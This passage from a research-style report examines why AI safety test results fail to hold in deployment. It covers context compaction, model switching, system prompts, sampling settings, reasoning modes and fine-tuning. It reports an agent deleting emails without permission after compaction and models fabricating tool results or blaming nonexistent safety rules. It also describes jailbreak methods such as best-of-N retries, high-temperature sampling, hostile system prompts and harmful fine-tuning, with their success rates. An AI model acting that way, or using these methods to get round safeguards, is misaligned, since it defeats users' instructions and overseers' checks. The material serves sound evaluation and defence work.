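Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied similar losses after a report of an agent deleting someone's emails. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, the user told it to carry on, and it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. The user's added message makes this comparison less well controlled than Chen's, which used the same final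 request with both histories.

Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions, but 13 still had them. Wang and colleagues describe one session in which the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. Such changes may explain some of those 13.

Across 15 constraints and three kinds of long session, summaries and other shortening methods kept 17% of the constraints on average. Keeping just the five most recent turns preserved almost none, since the constraint usually came at the start. In one set of sessions, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew towards 100,000. Most of these constraints had little to do with harm, and many were preferences about style or method, so the 17% average doesn't measure how often an agent becomes dangerous.

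Summaries seem to reverse instructions much less often than they omit them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) checked 269 constraints that people had confirmed in coding sessions, and a judge found that the summaries contradicted only three.

A tool can also leave a gap in the history. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines cases where a model calls a tool correctly but receives nothing usable. The model may then invent a value, treat missing data as zero, or blame a safety restriction that does not exist. If it states an invented value as a result, the history for later turns will contain a false record, even though nobody intended to falsify it.

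### Conversations that change models

A service may switch models in the middle of a conversation because of an upgrade, an outage or a routing rule. The new model then continues from answers that another model wrote. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of such a switch. The researchers had one model write every answer except the last and a second model write the last one. They then compared the second model's score with its score when it had written all the answers itself. They tested every pairing of nine models, with 200 conversations from each of two tests.

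On a test of following accumulated instructions, switching models changed the success rate by about −8 to +13 points. A quarter of the 72 switches had a statistically significant effect, compared with the one in 20 expected by chance. Many of the changes were improvements. GPT-5-nano gained 13 points when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the stronger model had set a good pattern to copy. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nearly 8 points when it took over from GPT-5-nano.

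On the other test, the models answered questions about a passage that remained in view throughout. Switching models still affected some scores, and the researchers suggest that the second model sometimes stayed consistent with earlier answers instead of rechecking the passage. If models also stay consistent with an earlier model's concessions to harmful requests, a safe model could become less safe after taking over from a weaker one. The study measured accuracy and instruction-following, so it does not test this.

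Some providers switch models for safety reasons. According to *claude fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's system card for that model, one of the model's safeguards triggers a fallback to an Opus model. If a fallback model receives the earlier turns, auditors should test its refusals on transcripts that the first model wrote.

### A fault that deleted earlier reasoning

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described an accidental change to conversation histories in a widely used product. Claude Code, a programming agent, normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the transcript so that the reasons for each change remain available to the model. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a feature to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, in order to make resuming faster and cheaper.

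A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the software could even remove reasoning from the task in progress. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The fault affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

The postmortem reports a loss of quality but not of safety, and it gives no measurements of refusals during those two weeks, so it is not evidence that deleting reasoning makes a model more harmful. It does show that a developer can break the assumption of a genuine history in its own product and have trouble detecting it.

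The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the problem harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a safety test that always started new conversations would never have triggered it.

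## The assumption that the system prompt is present, unchanged and secret

A safety score may depend on any of three separate assumptions: that the system prompt is present, that its wording is the same as in testing, and that attackers don't know what it says. A company that calls a model without any system prompt breaks the first, even if nobody has edited or leaked the provider's usual text. In 2025, someone edited the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok without authorisation, which broke the second, though the model still received a prompt. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, which breaks the third without changing the prompts themselves.

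### When the prompt is missing

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that Meta tested the safety of its Llama 2-Chat models with a system prompt that asked for safe and honest answers. Meta later stopped recommending that prompt because it made the models refuse too many harmless questions. Anyone who then ran the models without it was using a different configuration from the one that produced the published scores.

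The system prompt can make a large difference under attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports how often adversarial requests succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4 as judge, the attack success rate was 92% with no system prompt, 82% with a prompt that asked only for helpfulness and 51% with Meta's original prompt. With Llama Guard as judge, the rates were 95%, 93% and 74%.

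When requests were direct, the same prompt mattered much less for this model but far more for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lyu and colleagues collected 400 plainly worded harmful requests of kinds that models often comply with, and counted a reply as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the worst of five scores. Llama 2-Chat 7B gave harmful replies to 2.75% of the requests without Meta's prompt and to none with it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rates were 27.25% and 0.75%. On AdvBench, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate without the prompt was only 1.92%. A developer who tested only on AdvBench and ignored differences of less than three percentage points would have wrongly concluded that the prompt made no difference.

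### Fine-tuning with the prompt in place

Lyu and colleagues focused mainly on companies that fine-tune a chat model for their own task, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Developers usually use the same prompt during and after fine-tuning, so that the model runs under the conditions it was trained in. The researchers fine-tuned both models on school mathematics problems, with and without Meta's safety prompt, and then tested each version with and without it. The table gives attack success rates in percent on the 400 direct requests.

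| Fine-tuning on mathematics | Llama 2-Chat 7B, run without the prompt | Llama 2-Chat 7B, run with it | GPT-3.5 Turbo, run without the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo, run with it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.75 | 0.00 | 27.25 | 0.75 |
| Without the safety prompt | 11.00 | 1.08 | 22.75 | 4.50 |
| With the safety prompt | 6.83 | 18.08 | 36.25 | 27.00 |

Llama 2-Chat was less safe under the usual practice of using the prompt throughout (18.08%) than when the prompt was never used (11.00%). Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without the prompt and adding it afterwards, which kept the rate at 1.08%. With this method, Llama gained less in mathematics, solving 30.0% of problems instead of 33.5%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored less than one point lower.

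One explanation is that thousands of mathematics problems taught the model to comply whenever it saw that exact format, which included the safety prompt. The distillation experiments on chat templates suggested something similar. But switching to a differently worded safety prompt after fine-tuning with the first one did not solve the problem, and Lyu and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of the mechanism. The size of the effect depends on the training data. After fine-tuning on a general instruction set, the rates were 21.5% with the prompt throughout and 2.5% with the prompt added afterwards. After fine-tuning on medical conversations, they were only 3.75% and 1.5%.

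Adding 2,483 examples of safe replies to the mathematics data brought the rate of harmful replies to ordinary harmful requests close to zero, whichever prompt was used. The examples worked less well on 100 requests that began like a mathematics problem and ended by asking for a post encouraging dangerous behaviour. The Llama model still gave harmful replies to 12% of these when the prompt was used in both fine-tuning and testing, compared with 4% when it was used only in testing. This was a single training run.

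A company can therefore send Meta's prompt word for word and still lose most of its protection, because the prompt's effect depends on the model's weights. Testing the original model with and without the prompt would not reveal that loss.

### What a safety prompt changes

A prompt that raises refusals of harmful requests may help the model to recognise harm, or may simply make it refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements. Let p be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and q the share of harmless ones. Then

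discriminability = z(p) − z(q)

criterion = −½ [z(p) + z(q)]

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Higher discriminability means the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower criterion means that it refuses more readily.

The study covered 72 system prompts and 13 models. The average criterion was 0.30 with prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 with prompts that put answering first, and it was lower with refusal-first prompts for every model. Discriminability changed less, and the direction varied by model. For a model with a discriminability of 2.4, near the average, these criteria mean refusing 82% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones with refusal-first prompts, and 74% and 4% with answer-first prompts. Spelling out when to refuse and what to do in doubtful cases also lowered the criterion without reliably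 improving discriminability.

The results for the newest models rest on little data, since GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 of the requests used in this analysis. The main analysis also compared prompts only with one another, not with the condition that had no prompt. Still, the analysis suggests that a developer who tests a safety prompt only on harmful requests will overrate it. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) likewise reports that prompts emphasising safety made models refuse more harmless questions.

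Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with the system prompt from its chat app, claude.ai, and through its API without a system prompt. It found that the safety instructions in the app's prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single requests and in longer conversations. A business that builds on the API should therefore not assume that its product is as safe as the app.

xAI puts its refusal policy in the system prompt too. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that this "greatly reduces" harmful replies, and puts the rate with the policy in place at 0.00, but gives no rate without it. Nobody outside the company can work out from the card how much of the result depends on the prompt. The 0.00 also needs a correction, because xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that the tests in earlier cards had mistakenly covered only requests in English. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast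 Model Card* (2025) does give figures for one added instruction, though it concerned honesty. Telling the model to be truthful lowered its rate of dishonest answers from 47% to 21% when it reasoned before answering, but only from 63% to 54% when it did not.

Adding a safety prompt to an agent can make attacks on it more likely to succeed. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) tested 13 models connected to outside tools. A safety prompt lowered the attack success rate for seven of the nine proprietary models and raised it for all four open ones. Because the effect can go either way, a developer has to measure it on its own model.

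### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok answers posts on the social network X. Its behaviour there changed abruptly twice in 2025, and both times xAI blamed its instructions.

On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone made what xAI called an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", even in reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The next day xAI announced that it had reversed the change. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the person responsible had bypassed the company's code review for prompts and that xAI promised further checks. The company also began posting its prompts on the code-sharing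 site GitHub. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February.

The second change went live on July 7 at about 11 p.m. Pacific time and lasted 16 hours. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI paused its replies on the evening of July 8. In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company traced the fault to an update in code that ran before the model and described it as "independent of the underlying language model". Outdated instructions had ended up in the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI then removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new prompt, as Engadget's *Grok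 team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported.

To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the instructions to see what changed, a method called ablation. It blamed three lines, which told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to xAI, these lines together led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

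None of those lines told Grok to abandon a safety rule, so someone checking the prompt for dangerous instructions could easily have approved them. Willison's best guess had been that different lines were responsible, including one telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. Running the model with and without each part of the prompt is a much more reliable way to find a part's effect than reading it.

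The two incidents are useful but imperfect natural experiments. If xAI's account is right, the weights stayed the same while the behaviour changed within hours. The company said this explicitly only in July; in May it just blamed the prompt. It published no harm rates from before and after, and users who saw the news may have tried to provoke the bot. Willison quotes another developer who thought it credulous to blame the July posts on a system prompt update. That doubt is reasonable if it means that the same lines might have had little effect on another company's model, and it is compatible with the narrower conclusion that this model's behaviour depended on its instructions.

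The checks that xAI promised in May did not prevent the July failure, which came through a software update rather than a rogue edit. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), posted by Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked the company which checks it had introduced. Reviewing the prompt file alone would not have been enough, because other code could add text to the model's final input.

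Deliberate improvements to the prompt also break the assumption that it is unchanged. xAI apparently added instructions against misuse in late August 2025, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Such a change may well make the product safer, but a harm rate measured before the change no longer applies.

### When the system prompt is hostile

Developers train many models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a training method Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. When instructions conflict, system text takes priority over the user's messages, which take priority over text from web pages and other tools. For example, if a shop's system prompt limits the model to discussing orders and a user tells it to ignore that rule, the training rewards the model for following the shop's rule.

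Training a model to follow the instruction hierarchy protects a good system prompt from hostile users, but it also teaches the model to obey an attacker who controls the system prompt. That attacker could be the business that writes the prompt or anyone who tampers with the software that assembles it.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives an example. An automated auditor built detailed scenarios that pressed each model to help with misuse, and in one version it also overrode the system prompt. The table gives the share of cases in which the model cooperated.

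| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Agent tasks | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| System prompt overridden | 16% | 20% | 32% |

For Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, overriding the system prompt was no worse than the other tests. Grok 4.20, however, cooperated nearly twice as often when the system prompt was overridden as it did in ordinary agent tasks. xAI calls this a side effect of training the model to follow system prompts better. Two other results are consistent with that explanation. Claude Sonnet 5's performance against harmful system prompts declined slightly, and altered templates succeed more often against models that follow instructions faithfully.

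A second test in the same system card would not have revealed the problem on its own. When xAI placed standard jailbreak texts in the system message and sent single harmful requests, Grok 4.20 complied with 0% of them. Fixed texts and single requests are evidently much easier to resist than scenarios built to put pressure on the model. The figures date from April 2026, and xAI has since released newer models, including the one described in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

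One remedy is for the provider to rank its own instructions above the customer's. With Grok 4 Fast, xAI places a fixed safety policy before every conversation and appends the customer's system text to it. It trains the model to obey the customer and the user only where they do not contradict the policy. This also ensures that the policy is present, since a customer cannot leave it out. But the model learns this ranking through training and can fail to apply it. A provider can avoid the problem altogether by not accepting outside system text, as xAI does in its consumer version of Grok 4.

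### Whether secrecy should matter

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learned how it worked. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when everything except the key is known. A key is short, random and easy to replace, whereas a system's design is hard to change and many people have to know it.

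A system prompt is much more like a cipher's design than its key. It consists of ordinary sentences, the same text may be used in millions of conversations, and the model's replies reflect its contents. If it leaks, the company can reword it, but the new version has to produce much the same behaviour and will soon be just as easy to guess.

Unlike removing or editing the system prompt, leaking it does not change the configuration c, so the harm rate on a fixed set of requests stays the same. A leak may, however, change the distribution D of requests, because attackers can now tailor theirs to the prompt. A standard test set will always miss this effect because its requests are fixed.

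OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, lists system prompt leakage among ten major risks for applications built on language models. Its entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. OWASP sees the real risk in what developers have put in the prompt or left it to enforce, such as passwords or rules about who may see which records, rather than in disclosure itself. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot has a prompt that states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If only the prompt enforces the limit, a customer can exceed it by persuading the model to allow a larger transaction, even without having read the prompt. The bank's payment software should apply the limit itself. OWASP also recommends a separate system to inspect the model's output, because neither training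 nor instructions guarantee that the model will comply.

Anthropic has published the main system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, and xAI publishes those for its consumer products. Anthropic's comparison for Opus 5 suggests that a prompt can improve safety without being secret, though it does not show how well the prompt would work against someone who had studied it. Publication also gives outsiders some chance of noticing when instructions change, but only if the public copy matches the one in use. Willison criticised xAI in 2025 for updating its public copies by hand.

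Keeping a system prompt secret can slow attackers down. OWASP gives a scenario in which someone obtains a prompt that forbids certain outputs and then designs an attack around those prohibitions. Someone without the text would need more attempts, and the provider might notice them. This is a fair reason not to publish a prompt that lists, say, the signs a company uses to detect fraud.

Keeping the system prompt secret delays attackers, but for an unknown length of time, so the delay is a weak reason to rely on secrecy. OWASP points out that attackers can work out many of the rules by using the product and watching how it responds. Once one person has the text, they can share it with everyone, and the company may never find out. OWASP supports its position with reasoning and scenarios, not with measurements of how much a leak helps. A developer can measure that for its own product by giving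 the prompt to one group of testers and withholding it from another, with the same number of attempts for each. If the informed group does much better, the product's safety depends on secrecy, and the safety claim should rest on the informed group's result.

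## The assumption that replies are sampled in the standard way

A safety test usually runs the model with one decoding rule and collects one reply to each request. Users may raise the temperature, ask the same question many times, require the answer in a fixed format or turn the model's reasoning off. None of this alters the weights or the request, but it can change the reply.

### One distribution under several rules

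Suppose a model is choosing the first token of its reply to a harmful request, and only four tokens are possible. In this invented example, it gives "I" (as in "I can't help") a probability of 90%, "Sorry" 9%, "Sure" 0.9% and "Here" 0.1%. The first two lead to refusals and the last two to harmful answers. As with the question about the moon, a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Top-k and top-p remove the least likely tokens, and the software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

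| First token | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1 with k = 2, or top-p at 95% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "I" | 90.0% | 99.0% | 69.0% | 90.9% |
| "Sorry" | 9.0% | 1.0% | 21.8% | 9.1% |
| "Sure" | 0.9% | 0.01% | 6.9% | 0% |
| "Here" | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 2.3% | 0% |

A developer who tests at T = 0.5 would see a harmful opening about once in 10,000 replies, and a developer who uses top-k with k = 2 would never see it. At T = 2, more than 9% of replies start that way. The settings also interact. At T = 1, a top-p of 95% removes "Sure" because "I" and "Sorry" together exceed 95%. If the software first raises the temperature to 2, they reach only 90.8%, so "Sure" stays in.

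The software applies the sampling rule to every token, so a high temperature gives a reply many chances to drift away from a refusal or turn into gibberish. The gibberish used to make very high temperatures impractical, but newer cut-off rules adapt to how widely the model has spread its probabilities and keep the text coherent at those temperatures.

### Refusals at higher temperatures

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang et al., 2023) drew attention to this problem by showing that changing only the generation settings and the system prompt made open models answer many more harmful requests. Those models are now several generations old.

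Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the newest test of the same idea in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They gave seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B, 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model ought to refuse. They first recorded each model's greedy reply, the one it gives when the software always picks the most probable token. They then drew ten random replies at each of three temperatures, and three judge models labelled every reply by majority vote.

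At T = 2, an average of 91.9% of the greedy refusals were still refusals. The lowest figure was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on a set of jailbreak prompts. When each prompt was given ten replies, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts that a model had refused greedily, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. These are not attack success rates, because a reply that doesn't refuse may still be harmless, and some of the refused prompts were harmless.

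Refusals seem to weaken at the very start of the reply, where Qi and colleagues found that safety training has most of its effect. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful requests in one collection, and 87 of those replies opened with the same words. At T = 2, 43% of this model's replies to refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those matched no known refusal opening, and the rest refused in other words.

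Howard and colleagues used this to build a remedy. Their software starts a greedy reply and checks after each token whether it could still be a refusal. If the reply is a refusal, the user gets it. Otherwise the software discards the attempt and samples a reply at the high temperature. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3% and added 2% to 4% to the typical waiting time for other replies. The remedy doesn't help when the model complies with a harmful request even under greedy decoding, and someone running an open-weight model can leave it out. Some providers of hosted models no longer let callers change the sampling settings.

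At ordinary temperatures, the average harm rate may barely change while the labels given to individual requests change considerably. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models at temperatures from 0 to 1, with five random seeds at each. Full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%, possibly because some replies were too incoherent to be helpful. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels (refusal, partial help or full help) in different runs. Copyright requests were by far the least stable, and the few requests about self-harm were the most stable.

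A temperature between 0 and 1 would count as idle for these models under the definition used here, at least on average. But a developer who retests a few individual requests after an update could still mistake random variation for a change in the model.

### A sampling fault at Anthropic

Bugs in the software that applies the decoding rule can also change it. In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three separate bugs, which it described in a postmortem summarised in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. The other two affected how the servers generated tokens. A misconfiguration corrupted some output from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 for four to nine days. A hidden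 compiler bug broke a fast, approximate version of top-k for Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on September 17 in its notice *Model output quality* (2025).

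These accounts show that a server can sample wrongly while its recorded settings look correct. They describe the quality of answers and include no refusal rates, so they are not evidence that Claude became more harmful. In the four-token example, a bug that dropped "I" from the list would raise the share of harmful openings from 1% to 10%, with the temperature and top-k settings unchanged. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the top-k bug affected only one, Google's TPU chips, so a refusal test on one kind would not have covered the others.

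### One reply or a thousand

A test that collects one reply per request assumes that the user will see only one. But a person can ask again, and a program can send the same request thousands of times. By the earlier formula for independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, a failure rate of 0.1% gives at least one harmful reply in 1,000 tries with a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.368 = 0.632

or about 63%. About 3,000 tries would bring it to 95%. A test with a single reply to each of 500 requests would have a 61% chance of finding no failures at all, which is why a clean result needs a confidence bound.

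Real tries are not independent in this simple way, mainly because failure rates differ between requests. For example, two models might both have an average failure rate of 0.1%. The first fails 0.1% of the time on every request, so 1,000 tries at each would produce at least one failure on about 63% of requests. The second always fails on one request in 1,000 and never on the others, so 1,000 tries at each would produce failures on only 0.1% of requests. A test with one try per request gives both models the same score.

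How people repeat a request also matters. Greedy decoding should return the same reply every time, but rounding differences on busy servers can change it. Larsen got five identical greedy replies to 73% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B, but to only 18% with Qwen 2.5 7B. An attacker can learn from earlier failures and reword the request, which raises the chance of success on later tries, but a provider that notices the pattern can block the account.

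Judges' mistakes also accumulate. If a judge wrongly marks 0.1% of safe replies as harmful, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 1,000 tries per request. Larsen's judge did make mistakes, sometimes giving different labels to identical replies.

The best-known experiment on repeated tries is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by Hughes and colleagues (2024). Each try makes small random changes to a harmful prompt, such as altering some characters, so it varies the request as well as the sampling. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, describe the pattern it found. If S(k) is the average attack success rate after k tries per prompt, then

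−log S(k) ≈ a·k⁻ᵇ

where a and b depend on the model and on whether the prompt is text, an image or audio. With invented values of a = 2 and b = 0.3, success rises from 14% on the first try to 37% after ten, 61% after 100 and 78% after 1,000. If every prompt had the same 14% chance on each try, success would already be 77% after ten tries and almost certain after 100.

Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data for 159 prompts and found that the simple formula does hold for each prompt separately. The average rises more slowly because some prompts have a very small chance of success per try and still haven't worked long after the others have. Llama 3 8B was an exception, and its average rose faster than the power law predicts. Every prompt eventually worked on it, so there was no group of prompts with very low success rates to slow the average down.

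This makes it possible to forecast the result of many tries from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success varies across prompts according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. One parameter of the curve, α, controls how quickly risk grows. From the success rate after n tries, they estimate the rate after a larger number N:

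S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n))·(n/N)^α

For example, if 60% of prompts have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84%. In their experiments, forecasts from 100 tries to 1,000 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The forecast assumes that tries at the same prompt are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts.

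They also found that ranking attacks by their success on a single try can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes from Best-of-N did worse than a rival attack on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who used single tries to decide which attack to defend against first would have chosen the wrong one if attackers kept trying.

Anthropic has published results by number of attempts for prompt injection, though not for refusals. According to VentureBeat, one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a graphical interface, without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed in all 200 attempts.

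### Forced output formats

Businesses often need a model's answer in a fixed structure that other software can read, such as a form with named fields. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can enforce this during sampling. *ExtractBench* (2026) explains that the provider converts the required structure into rules for which tokens are valid at each step. The sampler then chooses only among those tokens.

Enforcing an output format, like top-k, removes tokens and rescales the rest, but it removes them whether or not they are probable. If a format ruled out both "I" and "Sorry" in the earlier example, the combined probability of the two harmful openings would rise from 1% to 100%. Real formats are rarely so extreme. The model can decline in a free-text field, but a form that accepts only a choice from a list may leave it no way to refuse unless the developer adds an option to decline.

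*Constrained Decoding* (2026) proves that forcing a format does not make a model's output worse if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Refusals may not meet that condition, because a model trained to refuse in ordinary sentences would not be expected to refuse in the forced format. Both papers cover performance on ordinary tasks, so the effect on refusals is still a prediction from the mechanism. A developer whose product depends on a forced format should run the safety test with that format enforced.

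### Reasoning switched on or off

Many recent models can use the same weights either to answer directly or to write out their reasoning first. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) treats this as a setting that the user chooses and defines a separate attack success rate for each mode. In several tests, Qwen3 models were less safe when they reasoned first, even though reasoning could give them time to notice that a request is harmful. The table gives the percentage of final answers that a judge marked as harmful.

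| Qwen3 model | Study | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6B | Latif and colleagues | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.7B | Latif and colleagues | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| 4B | Latif and colleagues | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| 8B | Latif and colleagues | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| 8B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 35.4 | 41.4 |
| 14B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 32.3 | 35.6 |
| 32B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 30.9 | 41.5 |

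The figures come from Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, and from *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025). The two studies used different requests and judges, so the figures are comparable only within each row. In the first study, the increase for the 8B model was close to the limit of what the test could distinguish from chance. *SafeRBench* (2025) also found that reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier, but it made mid-sized ones safer. So the direction of the effect can depend on the test as well as the model.

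*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared replies with and without reasoning more carefully, using four open models and 32 replies per prompt in each mode. The majority verdict was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. Where reasoning made a difference, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both, and reasoning made none of the four models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

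Their explanation is that these models have largely settled whether to refuse before they write any reasoning. A simple classifier that read a model's internal state at the first reasoning token could predict fairly well whether the model would refuse. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations seldom changed the outcome.

Reasoning can still help if it includes a check on whether the request is acceptable. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the reasoning before safe replies often included a question about this, while the reasoning before unsafe replies almost never did. This is only a correlation, but the paper also reports an experiment in which such questions were inserted into DeepSeek-R1 7B's reasoning as it was generated. The share of the model's replies to HarmBench requests that a judge marked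 as safe rose from 45.0% to 90.5%.

Reasoning also seems to matter in safety training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models gave more harmful responses when trained on refusals with the reasoning removed. Struppek and colleagues found that the larger gpt-oss model became much easier to exploit when they left its reasoning empty and prefilled the answer. Both results are reasons not to assume that turning reasoning off is safer.

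A single score can hide a difference between the modes. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 refused 93.75% of malicious computer-use tasks, averaged over results with and without reasoning. Refusal rates of 99% in one mode and 88.5% in the other would give the same average, so a customer who uses only one mode needs the figure for that mode.

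## The assumption that the weights are the ones that were tested

A safety score describes one set of weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its weights, and some providers of hosted models let customers train their own versions. People change weights for reasons that range from fitting a model onto a laptop to removing its refusals.

### Compression

Developers often release each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantisation stores it with fewer bits, often four, which leaves only 16 possible values within a group of weights, so 0.31 and 0.34 might both become 0.3. At four bits, a model with 70 billion parameters shrinks from about 140 gigabytes to about 35. Pruning, another kind of compression, sets the weights that seem least important to zero.

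Most of these compression errors are small, and they affect a refusal only if together they change which token the software picks. Suppose a model gives a refusal opening a 52% probability and a compliant one 48%. Under greedy decoding, a shift of three points toward compliance changes the reply, but it wouldn't if the refusal had 99%. Compression should therefore affect borderline requests first.

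Some compression methods may damage refusals more than general ability. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) describes earlier pruning experiments in which the regions critical to safety made up only about 3% of a model's parameters. A method that preserves average quality could damage those regions while barely lowering a mathematics score. This is an inference from where refusals are located in the model. The real effect will depend on the method and the number of bits, and a test of the full-size weights cannot measure it.

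### Ordinary fine-tuning

When a business fine-tunes a model on examples of its own work, the loss counts only errors on those examples, so nothing in the training preserves the model's refusals as the weights change. Refusals may also be easy to disturb because much of the effect of safety training lies in the first few tokens of a reply. Training on thousands of examples that start by answering the user shifts those tokens towards compliance.

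*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to the problem. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own computers, then sent each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of replies that got the worst score before and after fine-tuning.

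| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 examples of total obedience, none harmful | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 72.1 |
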